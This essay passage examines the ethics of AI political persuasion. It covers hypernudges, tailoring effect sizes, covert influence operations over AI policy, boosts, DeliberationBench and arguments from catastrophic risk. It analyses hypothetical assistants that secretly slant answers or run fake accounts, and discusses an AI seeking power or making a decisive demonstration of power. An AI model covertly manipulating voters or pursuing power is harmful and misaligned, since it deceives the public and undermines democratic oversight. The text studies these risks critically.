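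Version 1 would incur both penalties, because it is an AI and admits that it wants to persuade. Version 2 would avoid the penalty for persuasion, because it would look like informative contact. The voter would feel freer with the chatbot that was deceiving her, so how autonomous people feel is a poor guide to how well a campaign respects their autonomy. Participants only imagined the contact, though, and might react differently to a real conversation. Admitting an intent to persuade clearly lowered people's willingness to take part only in Britain, and the use of AI didn't clearly lower it in either country.

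These penalties make campaigns unlikely to disclose their aims voluntarily. If the advocacy group discloses its aims and the trade association doesn't, the group may lose half its effect on the people it talks to and some of their goodwill, while the association loses nothing. Each side can then say it has to hide its aims because the other does. A rule requiring both to disclose would remove that excuse and pass the mirror test. Both sides would persuade fewer people per conversation, and neither would gain an advantage from being less honest.

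## Adaptation, scale and control of the persuader

A voter who reads a disclosure notice knows that someone is trying to persuade her. She may not know what the persuader has learned about her, and she cannot control how many other voters it talks to. The early debate about nudging barely covered either issue, because the food in its cafeteria example stays where the director puts it and influences only the people who eat there.

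### How a hypernudge works

The legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, extended the debate to digital services. A hypernudge is her term for choice architecture that data and algorithms keep adjusting to each person. It works in a loop:

1. A system collects data about a person, such as where she is and what she has clicked on.
2. It uses the data to predict what will influence her, and arranges what she sees accordingly.
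3. It records how she responds.
4. It updates her profile and rearranges what she sees.

Yeung compares a speed hump with Google Maps. The hump treats all vehicles alike, so it also slows ambulances. If a driver ignores the route Google Maps suggests, it uses her position and live traffic to suggest another, which she can also ignore. The operator can also keep her data for other purposes and use what it learns from the whole population to adjust what each person sees.

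A campaign chatbot can run the same loop. If a voter says she is worried about jobs, its next message is about jobs, and if that doesn't persuade her, it tries something else. A good canvasser does this too, so adapting to a listener can't be wrong in itself. But the canvasser knows only what the voter tells him on the doorstep, while an assistant may remember a year of her questions.

Yeung's objection rests on a right to control one's personal data and a separate right not to be deceived. Companies can answer that users waived these rights when they accepted the terms of service. Yeung replies that, by one estimate, people would need 244 hours a year to read every privacy policy they encounter, and that nobody can foresee what a company will later do with the data. Besides, someone who agrees to share her data hasn't agreed to be deceived.

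Yeung's extreme case is what the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls "digital gerrymandering", in which a social media company arranges its feed to swing an election. She thinks that a notice disclosing that the feed serves the company's commercial success wouldn't authorise this. A notice disclosing that the feed favours the company's preferred candidates might, if users read it and were willing to leave the platform, but she doubts that they would do either.

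She also thinks that a theory built on individual consent leaves out what is at stake for society. A speed hump affects one or two cars at a time, but a single change by Facebook can affect millions of people. (The philosopher Philipp Koralus has a similar worry about nudging by AI systems.) Even if every user had consented, one company would have an unusual amount of influence over public life.

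The economist Stuart Mills (2022), in *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, replies that a hypernudge is a system of ordinary nudges that changes over time in response to feedback, not a new type of nudge. Tailoring alone doesn't make a nudge a hypernudge, and a hypernudge doesn't need sophisticated technology. In one American programme, a short computer script checked how far students had got with their financial aid applications and texted each one a reminder about the next step. Mills doesn't count this as a hypernudge, because the messages changed only at fixed intervals and in response to a single fact about each student.

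If Mills is right, the tests that apply to ordinary nudges still apply to each part of the system. But he adds that the whole system may burden people with avoiding the nudges, understanding them and putting up with being experimented on. Avoidance is the most serious burden for persuasion, because an employee opts out of a pension default once, whereas a person who resists a hypernudge faces a new one that takes her resistance into account.

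### Does tailoring make persuasion stronger?

Yeung calls hypernudges "extremely powerful and potent". For AI persuasion, the largest experiments suggest that knowing about the individual adds little. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of tailoring in a study of 76,977 British adults. They gave some models the person's initial opinion and reasons for it. They trained others on conversations that included people's demographic details and political views. The third method used such details to select the reply most likely to persuade the person. On average, tailoring added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method in any of the studies added more than one point.

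Two other kinds of adaptation had larger effects than personalization. A conversation persuaded people 2.9 to 3.6 points more than a 200-word message from the same model, perhaps because the AI could respond to what they said, or just because it could say more. Hackenburg and colleagues also used 56,283 earlier conversations to train the model that picked the most persuasive reply. This added 2.3 points for open models and about 0.6 points for commercial ones. At least for the open models, learning from many people's reactions increased persuasion more than having information about the person in the conversation.

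Other experiments found larger effects from tailoring, and Akbulut and colleagues describe the findings as conflicting. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages ChatGPT tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more influential than untailored ones, including on how much people were willing to pay or donate. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Salvi and others as evidence that personal data raises the odds of persuasion by 81.2 percent. But that experiment compared an AI given personal data with human debaters, so the figure combines the effect of the data with the effect of the persuader being an AI.

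The closest test of Yeung's loop is the small virtual reality experiment in *Sensed but Not Told*, where a chatbot received the participant's heart rate and pupil size after each turn. Participants moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the sensor data and in 12 of 46 without. However, only the chatbot that received the data also had instructions to infer the participant's state of mind and match its tone to it. In a pilot, judges saw emotional adaptation in 251 of 252 judgements when the chatbot had both the data and the instructions, and in 38 of 252 when it had the instructions alone. The pilot suggests that the data changed what the chatbot wrote, but not that the data made it more persuasive.

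Tailoring hasn't yet made AI systems hard for individuals to resist, but that is less reassuring for the electorate as a whole than for each voter.

### How a small effect can decide a vote

Suppose 100 million people vote on the licensing bill in a referendum. Without a campaign, the bill would lose by 50.4 percent to 49.6, a margin of 800,000 votes. An AI campaign then persuades a million voters, one in every hundred, to switch from no to yes, and the bill passes by 50.6 percent to 49.4. Each switch narrows the margin by two votes, so just over 400,000 switches would have been enough.

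(A one-point shift here means that one person in a hundred votes differently, not that opinion moves one point on a scale of agreement.)

The calculation assumes that the campaign reaches everyone, that the effect lasts until polling day and that nobody argues back. Relaxing these assumptions changes the result:

| Assumption | Votes switched | Share voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| The campaign reaches everyone, and 1 in 100 switches | 1,000,000 | 50.6% |
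| It reaches half the voters | 500,000 | 50.1% |
| It reaches half, and 40 percent of the effect lasts | 200,000 | 49.8% |
| It reaches everyone, but opponents win back 7 in every 10 who switched | 300,000 | 49.9% |

The 40 percent figure is realistic for a vote held one month later. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted some of their participants after a month and found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

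One switch per hundred voters is also close to Kalla's estimate for eight weeks of hidden persuasion, although the true effect may have been zero. If the estimate is right and half the electorate uses the same assistant, Version 3 could decide a referendum this close. An open campaign would have more trouble reaching voters. If it got the same reply rate as the midterm text campaign and had the full effect of Kalla's overt conversation, about 357,000 people would switch, just short of the number required.

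In practice, people do argue back. The brief warnings that Orchinik and Rand tested roughly halved the effect of AI persuasion, and the bill's opponents would run their own campaigns. A campaign can also provoke opposition. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that political groups funded by the AI industry changed tactics after a backlash from both parties. Most votes also aren't as close as this one, so a one-point shift usually wouldn't change the result.

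Still, the resistibility test has a gap. The campaign would change the law for everyone by swaying one voter in a hundred, even though that voter, like the rest, could have resisted it. Ordinary influences on voters, such as the order in which a search engine happens to list two articles, push people in different directions and partly cancel out, whereas a single persuader pushes everyone the same way.

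A large effect isn't wrong in itself. Every successful campaign changes enough minds to win, and if Version 1 won the referendum with sound arguments, the losing side would have no grounds to complain about the method. But it matters a great deal who has the power to move a million votes, and who can stop them from misusing it.

### Power that nobody controls

In *The Power to Nudge*, the philosopher Andreas Schmidt (2017) examines this kind of power in nudging. He draws on republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy which holds that people are free only if nobody can impose their will on them. He calls someone's power to influence your life "alien control" if you don't control that power.

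This differs from the usual idea of freedom in two ways. Uncontrolled power makes you less free even if nobody uses it, and interference you control doesn't make you less free. Schmidt illustrates the second point with a case from the philosopher Philip Pettit. A man who wants to eat less sugar gives his partner the key to the candy cabinet, and they agree that he can have it back at 24 hours' notice. The locked cabinet restricts him, but he controls the arrangement.

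Critics argue that government nudges amount to alien control, because citizens can't control what they can't see. Schmidt denies that nudges have to be hidden. Like Bovens, he asks only that a watchful person be able to detect each nudge and understand its purpose with reasonable effort. European farm policy is harder to understand than most nudges, and few shoppers know how its subsidies affect the price of their vegetables, yet citizens can still control those subsidies through elections, courts, the press and campaign groups.

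His later summary for a general audience, also called *The power to nudge* (Schmidt, 2018), gives the example of the Dutch law that made organ donation the default. Every permanent resident was to get two letters explaining the law and how to opt out, then a notice once they were on the register. They could still opt out after that.

Public nudging therefore needs democratic control, which Schmidt thinks is possible. He is more worried about companies, which seldom explain their marketing methods and have to satisfy shareholders more than customers. He concludes that people who dislike uncontrolled power should often want more public nudging. A government could replace a company's nudge, regulate it or counteract it, for instance by putting traffic-light health ratings on food packets.

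Schmidt's argument shows that democratic control is possible, but actual governments may not provide it. *Exploring the behavioural political economy of nudging* argues that nudges come from particular people in government, who may have their own interests, and not from an abstract planner.

Voters who dislike a pension default can elect a government that will change it. But persuasion about a law influences the same voters who are supposed to control the government. If a government used a public chatbot to win support for its own licensing bill, its victory at the next election would be weak evidence that voters approved, because the chatbot might have helped it win.

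For this reason, only some of Schmidt's remedies suit AI persuasion. A government that counteracts a company's hidden persuader with its own adds a second power that voters can't easily control. Regulating methods of persuasion is safer. Schmidt adopts Pettit's rule that officials must justify their decisions with reasons that are relevant to every citizen, regardless of party. A law requiring every campaign chatbot to name its sponsor can meet that standard, but one requiring every assistant to explain why a bill is needed can't, at least while citizens disagree about the bill.

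The theory may seem too demanding. A newspaper columnist influences a million readers who have no vote on what she writes, and giving them one would be a bad idea. But they have other kinds of control over her. They know who she is, and they can stop reading, answer her in public and read her rivals. It is reasonable to ask that people have the same kinds of control over an AI persuader.

Version 1 of the licensing campaign does fairly well on this list, although opponents can't easily answer arguments the chatbot makes in private. The concealed versions do badly because voters can't answer a campaign they don't know about. In Version 4, voters may even think they are answering a critic or reading a rival when one operator controls both accounts.

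Schmidt's point about unused power applies to honest developers too. If half the country relies on one assistant, the company that makes it has power over public opinion, even if it promises never to slant the answers and keeps that promise. Users would have some control if outsiders could detect and punish slanted answers.

### When the persuader has a stake in the law

An advocacy group that runs a campaign chatbot usually doesn't control it completely. The group writes the instructions, but it probably rents the underlying model from an AI company, whose training affects what the chatbot will say. The developer of a general-purpose assistant controls it, and may be one of the companies the bill would require to get a licence.

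Those companies and their leaders care a great deal about such laws. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations before the 2026 American midterm elections from AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and from individual executives and investors. The money went to super PACs, which raise and spend large sums on elections, and to "dark money" groups, which don't disclose their donors. These donations show that the companies have a motive to tilt their assistants, but they aren't evidence that any company has done so.

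A developer's stake in AI policy weakens the case for taking its assistant's arguments on trust, though it doesn't make them false. The employee in Levy's defence of defaults could presume that her employer had the staff's interests in mind, but a user can't presume anything similar of an AI company whose assistant says licences are unnecessary.

A judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from cases involving it. An AI developer can't quite do the same, because its assistant has to give some answer when a user asks about a bill that affects the developer. The developer could still have the assistant mention this stake, keep its lobbyists away from decisions about how the model discusses politics, and let independent testers compare the answers with what informed people on both sides consider fair.

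Users can also compare assistants from different companies, which helps when the companies want different policies. But if the companies all oppose licences, or all prefer licences that keep new competitors out, their assistants may lean the same way without any agreement between the companies.

### Covert campaigns about AI policy

Some covert campaigns have already tried to influence AI policy. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, both probably Chinese, that the company had banned. OpenAI thinks the first group belonged to a private technology company working for provincial governments in China. Its operators posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, with links to genuine news stories. The second group attacked American tariffs and technology policy. Its operators asked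 for cartoons that showed President Trump but never China's leader, Xi Jinping.

Neither group seems to have persuaded many people. OpenAI found no evidence that the first group's activity spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. It put the second group in the lowest category of a scale for influence operations, meaning the activity stayed on one platform and nobody else took it up. Most of the posts received little or no response.

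People ran both operations and used ChatGPT to write comments, edit images and help with the code for managing accounts. In Version 4, an AI system runs every account and adapts it to its target, so the failure of these cruder operations is only weak evidence that a fully automated one would fail. OpenAI could also observe these operators because they used its models. It would have had much less information about them if they had run an open model on their own computers.

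OpenAI has a stake in the matter because it needs data centres and because a connected network of accounts had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data was compromised. This doesn't discredit its findings, but it is a reason to want outside confirmation. A foreign campaign about electricity prices also doesn't show that Americans who worry about their bills are wrong.

Two further cases, both allegations, come from Model Republic, a site run by The Midas Project, a watchdog group that criticises AI companies. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, published on 10 November 2026, describes a network of more than 400 apparently fake accounts. Since November 2025 they had posted thousands of times about AI, mostly siding with the chipmaker Nvidia against limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. They posed as ordinary people, such as a nurse's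 aide and a pencil-sketch artist. Model Republic traces the network to an Israeli influence operation. Nvidia told The Midas Project that it had recently learned of the accounts and had tried without success to find their source. The accounts' support for Nvidia doesn't prove that Nvidia paid for them, and people can run fake accounts without AI.

The other article, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, followed on 16 November. It alleges that more than 80 influencers on X were "likely" paid to promote articles about AI, mostly without telling their followers. It cites as evidence that their links passed through a tracking address it connects to Urban Legend, a marketing firm. Urban Legend declined to comment. Radauskas (2026), in *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics*, also treats the claims as allegations.

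If the allegation is true, the persuaders in this case were human. They had an advantage over the fake accounts because their followers had already chosen to listen to them. One post did disclose that it was an advertisement and named its sponsor, Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. That post does much better on the mirror test than the others, whichever side it took.

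Under the same test, anyone who condemns fake Americans complaining about data centres must also condemn fake Americans defending chip sales. Supporters of the licensing bill can't complain only about the influencers who promoted the industry's views, because three of the articles in the alleged campaigns urged caution about AI. A duty to disclose payment should cover human influencers as well as chatbots, because in both cases the audience doesn't know about the payment. But AI gives regulators a reason to watch fake accounts more closely, because an operator can now invent more voters without hiring more people.

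Paid campaigns can also mislead voters by telling different groups different things. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns in the midterm elections. One advertisement praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", while another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". Google keeps a public archive of political advertisements, so people can compare these messages. Private conversations with a campaign chatbot leave no public record, which is another reason to give auditors access to the logs.

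## Boosts and deliberation as alternatives to nudging

Disclosure rules and audits restrain the persuader. Another approach is to make voters better at judging persuasion from any source. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) call such interventions boosts, which build people's competence to make their own choices instead of steering them toward a particular one.

One of their examples is a course for owners of very small businesses. It skipped double-entry accounting and taught them to keep business money in one drawer and household money in another, leaving an IOU whenever they moved money between the two. At the end of the month, they could count the business drawer and know their profit. This rule improved their financial practices more than standard accounting lessons did.

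| | Pension default | Drawer rule |
|---|---|---|
| What does it change? | The form | What the owner knows how to do |
| What happens when the programme ends? | New employees enrol at the old rate | Owners can go on using the drawers |
| Does it need the person's cooperation? | No, it works on people who never read the form | Yes, nobody can learn the rule without taking part |

Because a boost needs cooperation, its designer has to be open about its purpose, and people who don't share that purpose can decline. As a rough test for telling boosts from nudges, Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff suggest removing the intervention and seeing whether people go back to their old behaviour. They admit that a nudge repeated for years may leave a habit behind.

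This test doesn't work for persuasion, because an opinion can outlast the conversation that produced it even if the person gained no skill. This happened with the moral ratings in Teng and colleagues' experiment. A better test for a campaign is whether the voter can now judge the next argument she hears, including one from the campaign itself.

### Are boosts too weak or too slow?

A boost takes time and effort, whereas a default works because people do nothing. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff reply that some boosts take only minutes and others a few hours, but they don't claim that a savings boost would work better than Save More Tomorrow. Their best evidence that a boost's effects can last is a computer tutorial that taught people to turn probabilities into whole numbers, such as "10 out of every 1,000 people". Those people reasoned about risks just as well 15 weeks later.

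Sunstein replied that "some of the best nudges are boosts", because educative nudges such as labels and warnings already help people deliberate. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff accept that these overlap with short-term boosts, which help with a single problem. But they answer that no government controls how every drug company and doctor presents a risk, so people also need skills they can use where official labels don't apply. This answer is persuasive for AI campaigns, because a regulator can put a notice on the open chatbot in Version 1 but may never find the operator of Version 4's fake accounts. The brief AI-literacy warning that Orchinik and Rand tested could help against both, if people remembered it.

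A more awkward problem, which Bovens (2025) raises in *The ethics of boost*, is that people who understand a risk better may make choices that lead to more deaths. He describes a graphic comparing 200 women who go for breast screening with 200 who don't. Screening prevents one death, while three women have treatment they didn't need. Britain's National Health Service declined to publish the graphic, although its leaflet gives these two figures in words. Bovens wonders whether officials feared it would put women off screening, and suggests they might reasonably "boost a bit less to save a few more lives".

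This argument is weaker if supporters of the licensing bill use it to defend a campaign that keeps voters a little less informed. A health service has a public mandate to reduce deaths and can estimate that screening saves about 1,300 lives a year, whereas voters are still deciding, among other things, whether the bill would save any lives.

### Sunstein's choice engines

Sunstein's own proposal for AI still steers people, but tailors its recommendations to each person. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2024) describes a choice engine, which recommends options based on a person's answers to questions about herself and what she wants. A car buyer might see three models ranked good, better and best, with future fuel costs taken into account, and she can ignore the ranking.

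He was responding to evidence that mass nudges often reach the wrong people. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks had a smaller effect on people with poor self-control than on others, and the average person would have paid about a dollar not to see them. A choice engine could warn only those who would benefit. It could also require extra clicks for a choice it rated as bad. The strictest version could forbid the choice, and would then no longer be libertarian.

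Sunstein acknowledges the dangers. He asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling people an expensive car, and it gave him ten techniques, with a note about ethics before and after them. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) still argues that choice engines can preserve autonomy if the law guards against deception and manipulation.

A choice engine for the licensing bill would ask a voter about her values and recommend a vote. It would work much less well than a choice engine for cars. Anna, who thinks the danger from AI is remote, and Ben, who thinks licences would make it worse, both want to survive. The engine couldn't tell either of them how to vote without first deciding who is right about the danger. Sunstein's engines can also count harm to other people, for example by adding the estimated damage from each ton of carbon to the price of a car, but people don't agree on a figure for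 the harm an unlicensed AI model might do. The engine could usefully point out which clauses of the bill affect things a voter cares about, but recommending a vote would mean taking a side in the dispute.

Brendan McCord objects to choice engines even when their advice is good. In Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, he argues that a person who always accepts the engine's advice keeps all her options but loses the ability to judge them. He takes the idea from John Stuart Mill, who compared judgment to a muscle that grows only with use. McCord cites a study in which high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48 percent higher on practice work, then 17 percent lower on an exam without it.

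Schoolwork differs from choosing a purchase, and someone who lets an engine pick her refrigerator may spend the time she saves on decisions that matter more to her. The objection is stronger for voting, because a voter who lets an engine decide for her can't easily tell when its advice has begun to serve somebody else's interests.

### Koralus's philosophy tutor

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) argues that steering by AI could harm a whole society even if each recommendation looked sensible at the time. His argument starts from how societies learn. Many people try different things, see what happens and correct one another, and no central office sets most prices or decides what scientists believe. Koralus values this ability to adapt more than any particular result it has produced.

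Pension defaults show how a nudge can weaken people's ability to plan for themselves. When employers promised a fixed pension, employees could sensibly leave retirement planning alone. As those promises became rarer, people who had never had to plan were unprepared to start. A default that puts everyone in an index fund may suit today's conditions, but it leaves them just as unprepared for the next change.

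AI would spread this problem to far more decisions. An assistant that steers its users relies on a model of how the world works and screens out options that the model rates badly. Users then don't try those options, so nobody finds out if the model was wrong. Koralus adds that people partly discover what they value by making hard choices, so an assistant that makes those choices for them may also shape the standards they would use to judge the assistant. With the licensing bill, most voters might never think of Ben's worry about unaccountable companies if every assistant left it out.

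Koralus gives reasons for this worry but no measurements. An assistant might also do the opposite and suggest options a user would never have thought of. Whether it does depends on its design, which is the subject of the second half of his paper.

He wants AI to behave like a good philosophy tutor, who helps a student reach what he calls erotetic equilibrium. A judgment is in equilibrium if it would stay the same whichever relevant questions the person considered. Suppose a hurried customer on a food delivery app would order fish from a good restaurant nearby, and would make the same choice after an hour's thought. A banner announcing today's most popular dish makes her afraid of missing out, so she orders that dish instead. The banner may be accurate and removes no options, but it has moved her away from the choice she would have stood by.

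A tutor makes sure that the student has faced the main questions, sometimes without ever revealing his own view. An assistant that worked this way might ask Anna what evidence would make her take the danger seriously, and ask a supporter of the bill who would inspect the licensed companies. Both could keep their opinions. A choice engine, by contrast, would be finished once it gave them an answer.

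Koralus also asks who would buy an assistant that shows its user gruesome pictures whenever she wants a soda. Some people would, since thousands of gamblers a week used a button to lock their own betting accounts. For him, the important difference is who controls the assistant, and a user who asked for the pictures should be able to switch them off.

The weak point of Koralus's proposal is the choice of questions, because a skilful persuader can also persuade by asking questions. He would draw the questions from communities of truth-seekers that each user chooses to join. But a user who joined only communities she agreed with might never face a question that troubled her. For a disputed bill, it would be safer to include the questions that each side most wants the other to answer.

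### How DeliberationBench works

Researchers can already study how ordinary assistants influence people who discuss a policy with them, without waiting for Koralus's tutor. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared that influence with the results of deliberative polls, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed. The organisers of such a poll draw a random sample of citizens and ask for their opinions. The citizens then read balanced briefings, talk in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another and give their opinions again. The change is meant to show what the public would think if it had time to consider the matter.

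The benchmark uses four American polls from 2019 to 2023, with 393 to 962 participants each. They cover 65 proposals on 12 topics. Six are ordinary political topics, such as taxes, voting rules and energy. The other six concern AI chatbots, including how human they should seem and whether they may use a person's past conversations.

Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 Americans online. Participants rated policy proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, talked with an AI, and rated the proposals again. Three quarters discussed the topic, and the rest talked about travel. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4. Nobody told the models to persuade, and in the policy discussions their only instruction was not to reveal which model they were.

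About 44 percent of those who discussed a policy topic said the conversation had changed their views. Their ratings moved up or down by 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot proposals. Part of this is the normal variation when people answer the same question twice, but their views shifted significantly more than those of the travel group.

Hewitt and colleagues' main finding was that the more support a proposal had gained in the deliberative polls, the more it tended to gain after conversations with an AI. They found this pattern for both the political and the chatbot proposals, but not among people who had talked about travel. They also found no reliable difference between the six models' effects on opinion, although participants enjoyed some models much more than others.

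Deliberation in the polls had narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, but talking with an AI left it practically unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear, which political opponents in a discussion group are less likely to do. They didn't test this explanation.

### Do deliberative polls deserve to be the standard?

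People who disagree about a law can still agree on a fair way to discuss it, which is the best argument for using deliberative polls. Such a standard also satisfies the mirror test because it doesn't favour a side in advance. Hewitt and colleagues call their benchmark procedural for this reason.

But the benchmark compares the results of two procedures, and different procedures can have the same result. A chatbot that lied could score well by moving people in the same direction as honest deliberation had, while one that told people about recent evidence could score badly because the poll was out of date. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that similar results can have different causes and that a chatbot may sometimes improve on a poll. They advise developers not to train models to match the polls.

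A positive association is also a loose requirement. Suppose deliberation changed average support for three proposals by +1, 0 and −1, and a chatbot changed it by +1.5, +0.5 and −0.5. The changes correlate perfectly, yet the chatbot left support for every proposal half a point higher than deliberation did. Version 3 of the licensing campaign would be even harder to detect, because its assistant might be fair about everything except one bill, and a single odd result among 65 would barely affect the association. Hewitt and colleagues recommend examining large divergences one by one, and consider those that benefit the model's maker especially worrying. For AI policy, examining divergences individually is more useful than the overall score.

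The polls are also limited because experts still choose what goes into the briefings and all the participants were American. The chatbot proposals come from a 2023 forum that bears the name of Meta, which makes one of the six models. This doesn't show that the forum was slanted, but a standard for judging what AI systems tell people about AI rules should preferably come from a body with no stake in those rules. The proposals also don't cover licences for developers, so testing an assistant on the bill would require a new poll.

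Deliberative polls are therefore better at revealing a possible problem with an assistant's influence than at ruling one out. If an assistant moves voters one way and deliberation moves them the other, somebody should find out why, but the assistant may still have misled voters even if both move them the same way.

### The licensing campaign as a boost

Suppose the advocacy group gave up trying to win support and rebuilt its chatbot as a boost:

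1. The chatbot first asks the voter what she already thinks about the bill and what she would need to know to decide.
2. It presents the best case for the bill and the best case against. The group writes one, the trade association writes the other, and chance decides which comes first.
3. It makes a few claims at a time, each with a source that she can open.
4. It teaches her ways of checking claims that she can use elsewhere. When anyone cites an AI accident, for instance, she can ask whether the bill would have applied to the system involved.
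5. It has no target opinion, and its designers don't count changed minds as success.

The fourth feature does most to make this a lasting boost. Without it, the chatbot would be closer to a good leaflet, which helps with one decision. Bovens warns that we can't tell whether a policy is moral from a label such as "boost". The group could easily abuse this one by teaching voters to find flaws only in the industry's arguments. A fair version teaches them skills they can apply just as well to the sponsor's arguments.

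The group would spend its donors' money on publishing its opponents' best arguments, and some of its own supporters might change sides. It couldn't train the model on the replies that persuade people most, or ask sympathetic voters to write to the legislature. It would have to judge the project by whether voters could explain both cases and spot a misleading claim from either side. If the trade association ran a hidden persuader in the meantime, the group would probably lose support.

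An AI that only gives information might lose less influence if its evidence is strong. In *Just the Facts*, such an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories about as much as one that tried to persuade. But the evidence about the bill may be less one-sided than the evidence about most conspiracy theories.

An advocacy group has no duty to make this sacrifice, since openly arguing for a law is a normal part of politics. Boosts are better suited to a public body or a project that both sides fund. They are also a good model for a general-purpose assistant, whose users come to it for help with their own thinking.

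### Can an AI be neutral about rules for AI?

A chatbot can try to favour neither side of the bill, but its developer may have a stake in the outcome. The six models in DeliberationBench were very similar, which is only partly reassuring because models from different companies may share a slant.

The results on the chatbot proposals are more informative because they involve a comparison with citizens rather than with another model. People who talked with an AI about rules for chatbots moved in broadly the same direction as people who had deliberated. However, those proposals covered matters such as a chatbot's personality and sources, where developers have much less to lose than they do from a law that could stop them from training their next model.

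Presenting "both sides" also leaves out positions between them. Ben might accept licences if outside inspectors could check the companies that held them, but a chatbot given only the case for and the case against would have nothing to tell him about that option. Asking for the voter's questions first partly fixes this, because she may raise a possibility that neither side included.

A realistic aim is for supporters and opponents each to agree that the chatbot states their case as well as they could. They could test several companies' models for this and publish any differences. Most voters might still favor the same side after using the chatbot, because that side had the better arguments. A chatbot that hid this for the sake of balance would mislead them.

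## Whether the risk of catastrophe justifies stronger influence

A chatbot that presents both cases fairly leaves voters free to reject the licensing bill. If unlicensed AI could kill everyone, some of the bill's supporters will think that rules made for cafeterias and pension forms shouldn't get in their way. Their argument runs like this:

1. Unsafe AI could kill everyone.
2. Strong or hidden persuasion would make this less likely, for example by getting the licensing bill passed.
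3. Steering people without their knowledge wrongs them, but the wrong is tiny compared with everyone's death.
4. No open method would reduce the danger as much.
5. A small wrong is permissible if it is the only way to prevent a vastly greater harm.
6. So strong or hidden persuasion is permissible.

Much of this argument is hard to deny. Most people accept the fifth premise in some cases, such as lying to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. The third is also plausible, since dying is far worse than losing some control over one opinion, as users do with Version 3, the assistant that secretly argues for the bill. Researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, but the argument requires only a modest probability. The second and fourth premises are the weak ones.

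### Proposals to prevent catastrophe by persuasion

People who have proposed stopping unsafe AI by persuasion have mostly been more careful than this argument requires. They wanted an alternative to the traditional "pivotal act", in which whoever controls the first very powerful AI takes a single decisive step to keep anyone else from building a dangerous one. The usual example is destroying all the chips that can train AI.

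The Existential Risk Observatory member objects that people would build new chips, and that if nobody had explained why they mustn't, someone would have to suppress them forever. In the member's alternative, the aligned system would first demonstrate its power without harming anyone, then warn society and switch itself off.

The objection to destroying chips also applies to hidden persuasion. Voters who were secretly influenced to support a law may turn against it when they find out, so its sponsors would have to keep the secret for as long as they needed the law. An AI that wanted power would also have an obvious motive to argue for laws against building its rivals. People would therefore have more reason to believe an AI that shut itself down, provided they could confirm that no copies were still running.

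The demonstration of power is the most worrying part of the plan. Voters could hardly treat a warning as ordinary advice if it came from a system that had just shown it could overpower them. They also couldn't question the system afterwards, so it would have to leave evidence that others could check.

In an online discussion of pivotal acts, a commenter imagined an AI that persuades the world to step back voluntarily, with superhuman skill but without being deceptive or "consent-violating". (The commenter had since come to prefer international agreements.) These two limits exclude all three concealed versions of the licensing campaign, but they may not be enough. Costello and colleagues' chatbot slightly raised belief in conspiracy theories even when it was instructed to be accurate. A superhuman persuader might be far better at raising such beliefs, so it would also have to select its facts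 fairly.

Persuasion might not work at all. In another discussion, one participant pointed out that the world has not banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, even though its dangers are easier to grasp than AI's. Another participant doubted that a media campaign in the United States could stop a state AI programme in China. Both objections apply to hidden campaigns as much as to open ones.

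### A parallel case for secrecy

Bioethicists have debated a similar argument about moral bioenhancement, the use of drugs or other biomedical means to make people morally better. In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that humanity might need it, because science was giving people the means to destroy themselves. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* explains that they wanted it to be compulsory because the people most likely to cause a catastrophe are the least likely to volunteer. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes their comparison with "education or fluoride in the water". Persson and Savulescu have since moved away from compulsion.

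The bioethicist Parker Crutchfield went further in *Compulsory moral bioenhancement should be covert*. He argued that if moral bioenhancement ought to be compulsory, it is a matter of public health, and that a secret programme would promote liberty, equality, utility and autonomy better than an open one. Alexander Zambrano objected that a secret programme doesn't meet the conditions under which public health measures may restrict liberty, and that it undermines autonomy more than an open one would. Crutchfield rejected both objections in *It is better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement* (2019).

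Zambrano's point about autonomy seems right to the extent that people must know about a programme to campaign against it. But even if Crutchfield is right, his argument doesn't help the licensing campaign, because it starts from a treatment that ought to be compulsory for everyone. No state may force voters to support a licensing law, even if the law itself may force developers to get a licence.

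In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) defend an imaginary "God Machine", a computer that predicts people's decisions and prevents any decision to commit an atrocity. They hold that protecting the victims justifies the loss of freedom. This reasoning might apply to someone about to release a plague or start a model she knows is lethal. It would apply to a voter only if voting against the bill were an atrocity, and the trade association could equally claim that voting for it is one.

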